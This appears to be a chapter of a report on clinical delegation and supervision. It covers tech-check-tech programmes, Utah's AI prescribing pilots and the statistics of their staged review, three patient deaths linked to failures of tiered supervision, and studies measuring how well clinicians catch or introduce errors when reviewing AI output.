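Hospital pharmacies have found that specially trained technicians can check filled orders about as well as pharmacists. In "tech-check-tech" programmes, a pharmacist first decides whether the order suits the patient. One technician then fills the order, and a second, specially trained one checks that the drug, strength, form and quantity match it. Traditionally a pharmacist did that final check too.

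*Tech-check-tech* (Adams, Martin and Stolpe, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of such programmes. On average, technicians were 99.6% accurate and pharmacists 99.3%, so technicians were at least as accurate. These figures partly depend on how well the first technician filled the orders. If only four doses in 1,000 were filled wrongly, a checker who approves everything is 99.6% accurate. The comparison with pharmacists is more informative than either figure alone, provided both groups checked similar work.

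Checking a packet against an order suits a less-expert checker because the order gives the right answer. If the order is for 10 mg, the checker only has to see whether the packet is labeled 10 mg. A pharmacology degree doesn't make that easier, and a pharmacist may find the work duller.

The same programme would not have caught the clinic's dangerous diltiazem order. A technician comparing the packet with the order would be right to pass it, because the order says diltiazem. The pharmacist's earlier review is supposed to catch the interaction with bisoprolol. A clinic could therefore give part of its checking to a technician or simple software, but only after separating that part from the clinical decision.

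### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has gone further than these human programmes by delegating some prescribing decisions to software. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to suspend a state rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

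The first pilot, with the health-technology company Doctronic, covers prescription refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) incorporates the company's description of the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It may then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The case goes to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is clinically complex. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

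The dispute over the pilot centers on whether a refill is a routine task or a clinical judgment. Doctronic calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" in its proposal, yet it also promises an assessment that mirrors a physician's decision-making. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, replied that a renewal can depend on whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new drug interacts with the old one. Drug Topics (2026) quoted the objection that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. The refill decision therefore could not be delegated under the nursing standard. But Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the AI may ask more questions than the physician it replaces.

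In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to stop and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, but officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every refill before it went to a pharmacy.

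The agreement required a physician's prior approval for only the first 250 patients, then review after the fact for the next 1,000, and then a monthly check of 5–10% of renewals. The list of permitted drugs had nearly 200 entries, so the first stage would have averaged little more than one patient per drug. Utah later tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

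The same page tells patients that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, as signed in October 2025, the state will forgo certain disciplinary action against a physician who relies on the AI and acts only as the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue, but a named supervisor on these terms is still much weaker than the one Leng recommended, a doctor who manages a particular assistant.

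Nolla Health's acne pilot lets the AI make the first prescription, but only from low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. "Hard stops" block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, then checks a weekly sample. The second stage ends at the 500th patient, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

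The state's page describes a stricter plan for this kind of pilot. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. Later checks must cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event would return the whole pilot to prior physician approval.

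### What a clean run proves

Staged release resembles residency, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists a "digital residency" among possible long-term models for regulating such systems. How much the early stages prove depends largely on the number of cases. If the AI makes a mistake with probability *p* in each case, independently, the chance of no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

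*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 cases this is 2.95%. Even if the first stage of the acne pilot produced no errors, the true error rate could still be about one in 34.

| Pilot | Cases approved beforehand | Error rate still plausible | Cases by end of full review | Error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne | 100 | 3.0% | 500 | 0.6% |
| Refills, as first agreed | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |

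Rare errors are likely to go undetected. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream but would be harder to accept for a blood thinner. The refill pilot's original list included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

All these figures assume that the physician would have noticed every error. If the physician notices only half, a clean run of 100 is compatible with an error rate of 5.9%, and a clean run of 500 with 1.2%. The physician may also work from the same information as the AI. If the patient forgot to mention a drug, both can reach the same wrong answer, and the physician will count it as agreement.

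The pilots require physicians to agree with the AI at a set rate, which leaves room for some disagreement. In Legion Health's psychiatric refill pilot, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The 95% threshold for acne would allow five in 100, which is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Disagreements are not always errors by the AI, since physicians also disagree with one another. In Doctronic's early data, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. But the slides give no figures, so it is unclear how often reviewers agreed in either case.

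Sampling in the final stage can detect a sudden, widespread fault, but it misses most isolated errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets five wrong. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of the five. If a bad update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include at least one of them.

Updates also weaken the comparison with residency. A resident who has earned trust is usually about as competent the following month. Doctronic's proposal includes regularly updating the AI and using clinical outcomes to train it, so the system that reaches the final stage may differ from the one physicians checked in the first. Unless the AI returns to an earlier stage after a substantial update, the original count may no longer apply.

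TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but found limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation. The state has since begun a third-party evaluation of Doctronic. Its pilots are also more open than most AI deployments because the state publishes the agreements and anyone can check the arithmetic.

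### Conditions for the clinic

Four of the conditions for delegating clinical work also apply to an AI review chain: a bounded task, tested competence, a reachable supervisor and a right to refuse. The clinic delegates twice, once to the AI that drafts and once to the nurse who checks, and each delegation must meet all four.

The AI should not be the only check on the limits of a bounded task. Ordinary software can easily enforce an age limit or a closed list of drugs, but severity is harder. In the acne pilot, the AI assesses how bad the acne is, so a misjudgment could also prevent the hard stop from working. The BMA's point about minor complaints applies here too, and it suggests limiting the clinic's nurse by drug and by recorded facts, such as a recent kidney test, instead of by whether a case looks simple.

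Testing competence is easier with AI than with people in one respect, because cases accumulate quickly. The clinic produces 500 drafts in a day and a quarter. Even if all 500 were correct, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than two wrong drafts a day. The clinic might reasonably want 3,000 clean drafts, which would lower the highest plausible rate to 0.1%. Producing that many takes only seven and a half days, but checking them at the cytology pace of 2.4 to 4.8 minutes each would take a physician 120 to 240 hours. The nurse's competence needs a separate test, since a good AI would make even an inattentive nurse look accurate.

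The physician has to be reachable while the nurse is deciding, as in indirect supervision of a resident. A review the next morning may be soon enough for an acne cream, but it may be too late for diltiazem if the patient has already taken the first dose.

The right to refuse is the condition that the clinic is most likely to write into its policy but not honor in practice. The nursing guidelines require anyone who feels unprepared to refuse. Utah tells companies to treat a referral to a physician as the tool working correctly, and it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring less. A nurse with 72 seconds per draft loses time on every refusal, so the clinic would have to stop counting referred drafts against the nurse's daily total.

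## How has tiered clinical supervision failed?

Delegation is safe only if the less expert person notices trouble and the supervisor then acts on it. Coroners, courts and state officials have investigated three deaths in enough detail to show who saw the patient, what they knew, whom they told and what the supervisor did.

### Emily Chesterton

Emily Chesterton, a 30-year-old actor, went to her general practice in north London on 31 October 2022 with calf pain and breathlessness. Together these can be signs that a clot has travelled from the leg to the lungs (a pulmonary embolism). She saw a physician associate, whom she believed to be a GP (family doctor). The physician associate diagnosed a sprain and possible long covid and told her to rest and take paracetamol.

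A week later Chesterton's leg was hot and swollen, and she was out of breath after a few steps. She saw the same associate, who apparently did not examine her legs. The associate attributed the breathlessness to anxiety and long covid, and prescribed propranolol, a beta-blocker, for the anxiety. She took a tablet that evening, collapsed at home, had a cardiac arrest in the ambulance and died in hospital.

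Barbara Keeley, the MP for Chesterton's parents, gave this account in a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), drawing on the inquest and the practice's incident report. The coroner, who investigates unexplained deaths but does not decide liability, concluded that Chesterton "should have been immediately referred to a hospital emergency unit". Referral after either appointment would probably have saved her.

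The associate did not consult a doctor after either visit, so no supervisor had a reason to step in. Two safeguards could still have involved a doctor. Physician associates could not prescribe, so a supervising GP had to sign for the propranolol. Keeley told MPs that this oversight appeared to have been missing, which leaves open whether a GP signed without reviewing the case or nobody signed at all. The practice's incident report also said patients should not see an associate twice for the same condition. That rule would have sent Chesterton to a doctor on 7 November even though the associate saw no danger, but reception staff did not apply it.

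The practice later questioned whether the associate could recognise an unwell patient, and described her as overconfident and lacking insight into the limits of her knowledge. Its supervision depended largely on her asking for help, which someone with those weaknesses is unlikely to do.

Bindmans' *Relevant Aspects of Coronial Law* (2025) lists the same weakness among the themes of four deaths, including Chesterton's. It argues that an associate who has to decide which cases the supervisor hears about is in effect working unsupervised. This is one side's reading, because Bindmans was representing Chesterton's parents and a doctors' group in a court case against the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors and, since December 2024, associates. However, Pulse's *Coroner calls for action on misleading physician associate title* reports that the coroner in Pamela Marking's case,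 another of the four, was also concerned about "inadequate supervision or excessive delegation" of undiagnosed emergency patients.

The parents wanted the GMC to set limits on associates' work and clearer standards for supervising them. The GMC replied that nobody could draft meaningful limits, and that trying might harm patients by lengthening waiting lists. The High Court dismissed the claim on all grounds in September 2025. The claimants had to show that the GMC acted irrationally or failed in its legal duties (Lambert, 2025, *R (Anaesthetists United Ltd) and Others v General Medical Council*), so their defeat does not show that this kind of supervision is safe.

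### Libby Zion

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, arrived at New York Hospital on the evening of 4 March 1984 with a high fever and strange jerking movements. She was sometimes cooperative and sometimes agitated, and she was taking phenelzine, an antidepressant. According to Lerner's *Libby Zion*, the residents who examined her suspected a viral illness and admitted her for fluids and observation. They consulted by telephone with Raymond Sherman, the family's doctor and the attending physician responsible for her.

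To stop the shaking, the doctors gave her meperidine, an opioid that can interact fatally with phenelzine. She also received haloperidol, a sedating antipsychotic, and staff restrained her after her parents went home. Towards morning her condition suddenly worsened, and she died of cardiac and respiratory arrest.

Cohen (2014), in *The Lasting Legacy of a Case that was Lost*, describes a system in which third-year residents helped train second-years, second-years helped train interns, and attendings were technically in charge of everyone's patients. According to the reference article *Zion v. New York Hospital*, an official report criticised the hospital because the third-year residents had not supervised the others in person and because trainees could work for 36 hours without relief.

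The family's lawyers argued that the doctors chose meperidine after learning about the phenelzine. If so, the doctors had the information they needed but did not know that the two drugs interact, like the invented clinic's nurse who sees both heart drugs on the list. A supervisor on the telephone could have caught the mistake only if the residents mentioned both drugs, and they would have had little reason to mention an interaction they had not recognised.

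Despite the fame of the case, it is far from certain that better supervision would have saved Zion. The autopsy attributed her death to pneumonia in both lungs. Vanity Fair's *Who Killed Libby Zion* (1988) reported that thousands of pages of testimony had not established why she died, and that no hard evidence showed a wrongly given drug had killed her. New York State nonetheless fined the hospital $13,000 for its "woeful" treatment of her. The state later limited residents' hours and required stricter supervision, under what are still known as the Libby Zion rules, and hospitals across the country also changed their practice.

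### Jack Adcock

Jack Adcock, aged six, had Down's syndrome and a repaired hole in the heart. On 18 February 2011 his GP sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhoea, shallow breathing and slightly blue lips. He had pneumonia, which had already caused septic shock, in which blood pressure drops and organs begin to fail.

Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a registrar about two years from finishing her training, was the most senior junior doctor on duty. It was her first acute shift since her recent return from 14 months of maternity leave. She was covering the children's assessment unit, the emergency department and the ward. The table is based on the two court judgments on whether she should keep her licence, *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018) and *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba* (Ouseley, 2018).

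| Time | What happened | What passed between staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10.15 am | Jack arrives limp and unresponsive | The ward sister asks Bawa-Garba to assess him |
| About 10.45 am | She diagnoses gastroenteritis, gives fluids and orders blood tests; a quick blood test already points to shock | She does not call a consultant |
| 12.01 pm | A chest X-ray shows pneumonia | By her account, nobody tells her that it is ready |
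| 3 pm | She sees the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics, which the nurses give an hour later | By her account, a nurse does not mention Jack's recent high temperature |
| About 4.15 pm | The laboratory results arrive after a computer failure, with signs of infection and failing kidneys | |
| 4.30 pm | The consultant arrives for the shift handover | She reports pneumonia and a high infection marker, but says that Jack is much improved and "bouncing about" |
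| 6.30 pm | She speaks to the consultant again | She raises no concerns |
| 7.45 pm | Jack's heart fails, and he dies at 9.20 pm | |

The consultant knew more than the handover summary conveyed. *Back to blame*, Deborah Cohen's 2017 report for the *BMJ*, describes the court evidence that he had written down two of Jack's results, a blood pH of 7.084 and a lactate of 11.4. A healthy pH is about 7.4 and a healthy lactate is below about 2, so both figures pointed to a critically ill child. He did not examine Jack. He said Bawa-Garba had not specifically asked him to and that he would have expected her to "stress" the results.

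Jonathan Cusack, a consultant who supervised Bawa-Garba after Jack's death and gave evidence for her, replied that a trainee might not grasp what such a result meant but a consultant should. He considers it part of a consultant's job to notice when juniors have missed a sick patient. Another consultant, David Grant, would not discuss the details of the case but said senior staff have a duty to look for incongruities in what juniors tell them. In this case, a pH of 7.084 was highly inconsistent with a child who was bouncing about.

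Prosecutors first decided not to charge Bawa-Garba, but reversed that decision after the 2013 inquest. In November 2015 a jury convicted her and a nurse of gross negligence manslaughter and acquitted the ward sister. The judge had told the jury that the conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad" for a conviction. He gave Bawa-Garba a two-year suspended sentence and said that Jack's apparent improvement had falsely reassured her.

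In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended Dr Bawa-Garba for a year. It found that she had since practised safely for almost four years, and that the hospital's own failings included staff shortages, poor handover and the lack of any automatic review by a consultant. The General Medical Council appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register, holding that the tribunal had in effect softened the jury's verdict. In August the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision and restored the suspension (Blake Morgan, *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*, 2018). The court reasoned that the jury had judged her past conduct, whereas the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future and could take the hospital's failings into account. In April 2019 a tribunal allowed her to return to practice under close supervision.

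The GMC's barrister argued that the missing automatic review was of no consequence because Bawa-Garba could have called a consultant at any time. Ouseley accepted that the missing review could not have changed the verdict. The barrister's argument may be right about her guilt, but it is a poor argument about safety, because a doctor who wrongly believes that a child is recovering has no reason to call.

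### What malpractice claims add

The largest body of evidence on failed supervision comes from lawsuits. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Medical Errors Involving Trainees*, reviewed closed malpractice claims from five US insurers and analysed 240 in which a trainee's error helped injure a patient. Physician reviewers judged that a lack of supervision contributed to 54% of these errors, compared with 7% of errors that did not involve trainees. Handover problems contributed to 20%, compared with 12%.

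Part of the gap in supervision comes from the definition, because a fully trained doctor rarely has a supervisor whose absence could count as a cause. Errors of judgment contributed to 72% of the trainees' cases and a lack of technical competence to 58%, most often in diagnosis and patient monitoring. Juniors need those same skills to know when to call for help. If the same gap in knowledge causes both the mistake and the failure to ask for help, a supervisor who waits for a call will tend to miss the worst cases.

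Errors involving trainees had an average of 3.8 contributing factors, compared with 2.5 for other errors. Jack Adcock's death fits that pattern. A mistaken diagnosis, a computer failure, a late X-ray review and an uninformative handover all happened on the same day. Removing any one of them might have helped, so it is hard to say how much difference better supervision alone would have made.

Claims also lack a denominator. They show how often supervision was missing when a patient was harmed and sued, but not when nothing went wrong. Suppose consultants examine only half of the children they hear about at handover. If a study then found that the consultant had not examined the child in half of all deaths, this would be no evidence that examining children saves lives. To estimate the danger of missing supervision, researchers would also need to count the cases without harm, as Burns and colleagues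 did for anaesthesia staffing.

The three deaths are a far more selective sample. Bindmans' *Claimants' Skeleton Argument* (2025) points out that only deaths lead to coroners' findings and calls the four associate cases the tip of an iceberg. That is a fair point about near misses, which rarely leave a public record, but the same selection also hides every consultation that went well. About 6,000 associates were working in Britain at the end of 2024. Turning four deaths into a rate would require knowing how many patients associates saw, and comparing them with doctors would require a similar count of doctors' fatal mistakes.

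In the High Court, Bawa-Garba's barrister made the related argument that the hospital's safety nets had failed on the same day as she did, and that equally serious failings on another day might have harmed nobody and led to no proceedings. Ouseley thought this argument had force, but it did not change his decision. The argument also means that a chain can be badly supervised for years without producing anything that would show up in an inquest or a claims study. An organisation that judged its AI review chain by the absence of disasters would have the same problem.

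Hindsight also affects the accounts. A prosecution expert testified that any competent junior doctor would have recognised Jack's shock from the blood results. A defence expert said that septic shock was hard to diagnose and that Jack's symptoms were subtle. Both experts knew the outcome when they testified, which Bawa-Garba did not know while she was treating Jack.

### Four ways the chain breaks

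The cases can show how supervision fails, though not how often. The failures fall into four groups, and one patient's care can involve several.

| What failed | Clinical example | Would an AI review chain share it? |
|---|---|---|
| The junior did not recognise the danger | Chesterton's associate diagnosed a sprain, then anxiety | Yes, and probably more often where the reviewer knows less than the AI |
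| The junior recognised it but did not call | None of the three cases clearly shows this | Partly: the human reviewer may hesitate, and software may not display its doubts |
| The junior called but the supervisor did not grasp the danger | The consultant heard that Jack was much improved | Yes, wherever the supervisor relies on a summary |
| The supervisor approved without looking | Possibly the propranolol prescription | Yes, and the workload may make it routine |

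Failure to recognise danger is the hardest of these for a supervisor to correct, because the supervisor does not know that anything is wrong. The clinic's diltiazem order would get through in this way, leaving the physician in the same position as the GPs at Chesterton's practice. An AI could make the error more persuasive by explaining it fluently, much as "long covid" offered an innocent explanation for Chesterton's breathlessness.

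A rule that automatically escalates certain cases does not depend on the reviewer's insight, and software could apply the practice's rule about second visits more reliably than a busy receptionist. But its success would depend on what it checked for. Chesterton's first diagnosis was a sprain with possible long covid, and her second was anxiety with long covid. A program that checked for the same main diagnosis twice would have missed her case, while one that checked for repeated breathlessness would have flagged it.

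It is hard to establish afterwards that someone recognised a danger and kept silent, because that depends on what they privately thought. By Bawa-Garba's account, a nurse knew about Jack's temperature and did not tell her, but this does not show that the nurse thought it dangerous. Juniors avoid calling seniors for many reasons, including fear of looking incompetent. An AI has no reputation to protect, but it might calculate that a draft order is doubtful while the reviewing nurse's screen shows only the order. The reviewing nurse might also have doubts and keep quiet to save time.

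The Leicester handover is the clearest warning against relying on a summary to pass a case safely between tiers. Bawa-Garba passed on some alarming information along with a reassuring account, and the account seems to have outweighed the information. In the clinic, the physician would read the nurse's note and the AI's justification without having met the patient, so a phrase such as "tolerating treatment well" could be falsely reassuring in the same way. Sending the original test results with the summary would help, as would an automatic alert for dangerous values, but both have limits. In Leicester, the consultant had the figures in his notebook, and the computer failure had stopped the hospital's system from highlighting abnormal results that day.

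Supervisors can approve without looking even when they are not careless. In the Zion case, the attending responded to the residents by telephone, so he could judge only what they described and could not see the patient's movements or read her chart. The clinic's physician can open the full record, which the attending could not do by telephone in 1984, but does so only for the cases that the nurse refers. Investigators in the hospital cases treated the absence of a senior doctor's review as something that had gone wrong, whereas the clinic's system is designed to omit that review whenever the nurse approves a draft.

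## Can a less-expert reviewer catch an AI's errors?

For most of the clinic's drafts, the nurse makes the last decision. Whether that decision improves the drafts depends on how often the AI is right (*a*), what share of its errors the nurse corrects (*c*), and what share of its correct drafts the nurse spoils (*h*). After review, the share of correct drafts is:

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Accuracy after review is the share of drafts that were correct and stayed correct, plus the share that were wrong and that the nurse corrected. Suppose the nurse corrects 40% of errors and makes a harmful override, changing a correct draft to a wrong one, on 3% of correct drafts. If the AI is right 80% of the time, review raises accuracy to 85.6%, but if the AI is right 95% of the time, review lowers accuracy to 94.15%.

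| AI accuracy | Wrong drafts out of 400 | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 32 | 9.6 | 57.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 8 | 11.4 | 23.4 |
| 99% | 4 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 14.3 |

Review helps only while the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *h*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the nurse corrects and *h* is the share of correct drafts that the nurse makes wrong. In this example, the threshold is 93%. As the AI improves, the nurse has fewer errors to correct and more correct drafts to get wrong. At 95% accuracy, raising *c* by ten percentage points fixes two more drafts a day, but raising *h* by one percentage point spoils 3.8 more.

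The formula gives all errors equal weight, which can make review look worse than it is. Stopping one dangerous diltiazem order may be worth a dozen needless changes to harmless drafts. The nurse can also refer a doubtful draft to the physician instead of changing it, and a false alarm then mostly takes up the physician's time. The nurse's *c* and *h* also vary with the AI, the case and what the nurse can see.

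### How much expertise protects

The best-known test of expertise is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

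Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced readers to grade correctly, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be, so accuracy may drop by a different amount in a real clinic.

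In a smaller study, the AI's errors hardly affected reviewers with more training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI rated too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The overall accuracy of more senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, fell only from 90.7% to 89.3% when the estimate was wrong.

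The senior residents may have had an easier task than Dratsch's radiologists, because they read written descriptions of the findings and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The senior residents also distrusted the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in them was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the juniors.

AI seems to change the answers of less expert readers more, for better as well as worse. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without commercial AI software. The AI wrongly flagged a spot on half the scans. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers confidently dismissed those spots in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7 and recommended 21 follow-up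 MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers confidently dismissed the spots in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

But the same software helped the least experienced readers find 100% of real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. It was both their best available help and their main source of false alarms. With only three readers at each level, one unusual reader could have shifted these figures a lot.

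*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much weaker AI with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other problems on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, both groups' accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers after seeing the AI's diagnosis (32.7% against 19.3%). However, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

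Reviewers who change their minds because of an AI are not always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some who changed the grade said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A nurse is reviewing when the AI's output makes her look again, but not when it merely makes her feel surer.

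General training about AI may not replace knowledge of the subject. Sánchez describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly after wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may be how people take advice in general rather than how they treat machines.

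Reviewers could also lose expertise as they use AI. In four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after, and other changes could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, a reviewer's *c* could fall after the clinic has measured it.

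### When the AI is better than its reviewers

A clinic needs to know whether a doctor's review improves an AI's work. Doctors often do better with an AI than without one, but their review can still make the AI's work worse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA and let them keep or change their first answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

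Those changes are to the physicians' answers, whereas *c* and *h* concern the AI's. The published counts are enough to calculate both. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). When it was wrong, the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions. When it was right, they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of 644. They would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying CORA every time.

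*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. In 5,264 assisted readings, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's error only 12 times.

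The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so this does not show that the pathologists were good at resisting its errors. In 93 of the 120, the final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI usually failed to correct them rather than misled them. The AI alone was 97.7% accurate on these cases, six percentage points higher than the pathologists using it.

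The table puts three studies into the terms of the formula. The values for *c* and *h* come from their published counts and percentages.

| Study | AI alone | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*h*) | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | 57.1% | 58% | 37% | 60.6% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 87.5% | 34% | 10% | 82.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 97.7% | 22% | 7% | 91.7% |

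Human judgment improved results only for the weakest AI. A reviewer with the same rates as the dermatology physicians or the pathologists would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time. The hypothetical nurse's 3% rate of harmful overrides looks optimistic compared with the rates for any of these groups.

The share of errors corrected also fell as the AI improved. The three studies differ too much to prove a trend, but one is plausible because a better AI already gets the easy cases right, so its remaining errors tend to be ones that people also find hard. Before seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were right in 73% of the decisions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. The pathologists, working without the AI, were right in at most a third of the readings where it later erred. With Rainey's weak AI, however, participants had done better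 on the X-rays it got wrong than on those it got right, so there were many errors they could catch.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show the overall loss, so it may not be a stable feature of working with AI.

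All these people were making their own diagnoses with the AI's help, so many of the "spoiled" outputs are cases in which someone stuck with their own wrong answer. The clinic's nurse starts from a finished draft and has to act to change it. The nurse would therefore probably spoil fewer correct drafts and also catch fewer errors.

### Physicians editing an AI's drafts

The study of g-AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients and drafting a plan, is closer to the clinic's arrangement because its reviewers edited finished drafts. Vedadi and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, all of whom had supervised others. Each reviewer saw the case note, the proposed message to the patient and the full transcript. They did not know whether the interviewer was the AI, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, or an early-career physician. The researchers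 told the reviewers to act as though they were responsible for what happened to the patient.

Independent physicians then graded the work before and after editing, across the same 60 simulated cases for each type of interviewer.

| Who wrote the draft | Edits improved the diagnosis | Edits did not improve it | Reviewer released the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
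| Early-career physicians | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The 93.3% of AI cases in which editing did not improve the diagnosis include some that needed no change, so that figure is not a failure rate. The more worrying result is that edits made the AI's diagnosis worse in 13 cases (21.7%) and better in 4. Edits to the human juniors' diagnoses tended to improve them.

The AI's drafts left less room for improvement than the clinicians' drafts. According to an automated grader, the AI listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of its cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Some of the harmful edits may also have been matters of taste. The AI wrote long notes, and reviewers often shortened them by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. A grader might mark down the shorter note even if a busy colleague would prefer it. Vedadi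 and colleagues suggest that reviewers and graders may have had different uses for the notes in mind, such as billing or further care.

Reviewers did consistently correct details that the AI had made up. They had the transcript beside the note, so they could check whether the patient had said something. Correcting a diagnosis was much harder because it required them to reason better than the AI from the same facts.

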